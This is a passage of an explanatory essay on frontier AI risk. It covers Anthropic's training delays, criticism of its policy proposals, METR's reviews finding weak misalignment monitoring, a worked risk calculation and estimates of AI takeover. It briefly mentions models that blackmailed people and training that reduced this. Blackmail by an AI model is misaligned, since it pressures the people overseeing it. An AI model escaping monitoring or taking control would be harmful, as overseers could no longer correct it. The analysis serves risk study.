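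Anthropic has adopted weaker measures of its own. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, except for work on safety and security. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either promise, because the company chose the original date and decides which research counts as safety work. The blog accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned one in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

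David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes companies that bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that they can afford and new competitors can't. Anthropic could pay for risk assessments more easily than a start-up could, so the charge deserves an answer, which depends on details such as how large a company must be before the rules apply and who chooses the evaluators. A rule that benefits a company isn't necessarily bad. Safety inspections, for example, benefit both airlines with good maintenance and their passengers.

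Mowshowitz criticises Amodei from the other side. Anthropic hopes to lead by example, which means staying near the front of the race, and Mowshowitz thinks this encourages others to race too. A law binding every American company would reduce that problem but wouldn't bind companies elsewhere.

### Low risk because of limited ability

People also keep control of today's models partly because the models aren't capable enough to take it. The best evidence for this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.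 They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in giving the models good aims.

Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. After seeing material that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

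Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as very unlikely. If a model did have it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also says that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

If the risk of a catastrophe is low mainly because AI models are not yet able to cause one, it can rise as the models improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The overall risk is 0.05%. If later models are no better aligned and no better guarded, but the 1% rises to 50%, the overall risk becomes 2.5%, or 50 times as high. This could happen without anyone making a mistake or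 relaxing a rule, because companies are trying to make their models more capable.

AI models are improving quickly. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a later METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. At double speed, a 90-day wait holds back about as much progress as a six-month wait would have before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

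None of this shows that the next models will be dangerous. Better alignment and monitoring could replace limited ability as the main safeguard, and Anthropic's success in reducing blackmail suggests that training can help. But these replacements have to be ready before models become too capable for the old safeguard to work. Christiano therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, while they still lack the security and institutions they would need to stop later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. That number is a judgement, and LeCun's would be close to zero. Preparing early makes sense without settling which of them is right, because a delay of some months is a small sacrifice even if the chance is one in a hundred.

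A cap on perplexity would also not limit robots that could replace the human workers an AI still depends on. Such robots could make the same model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.
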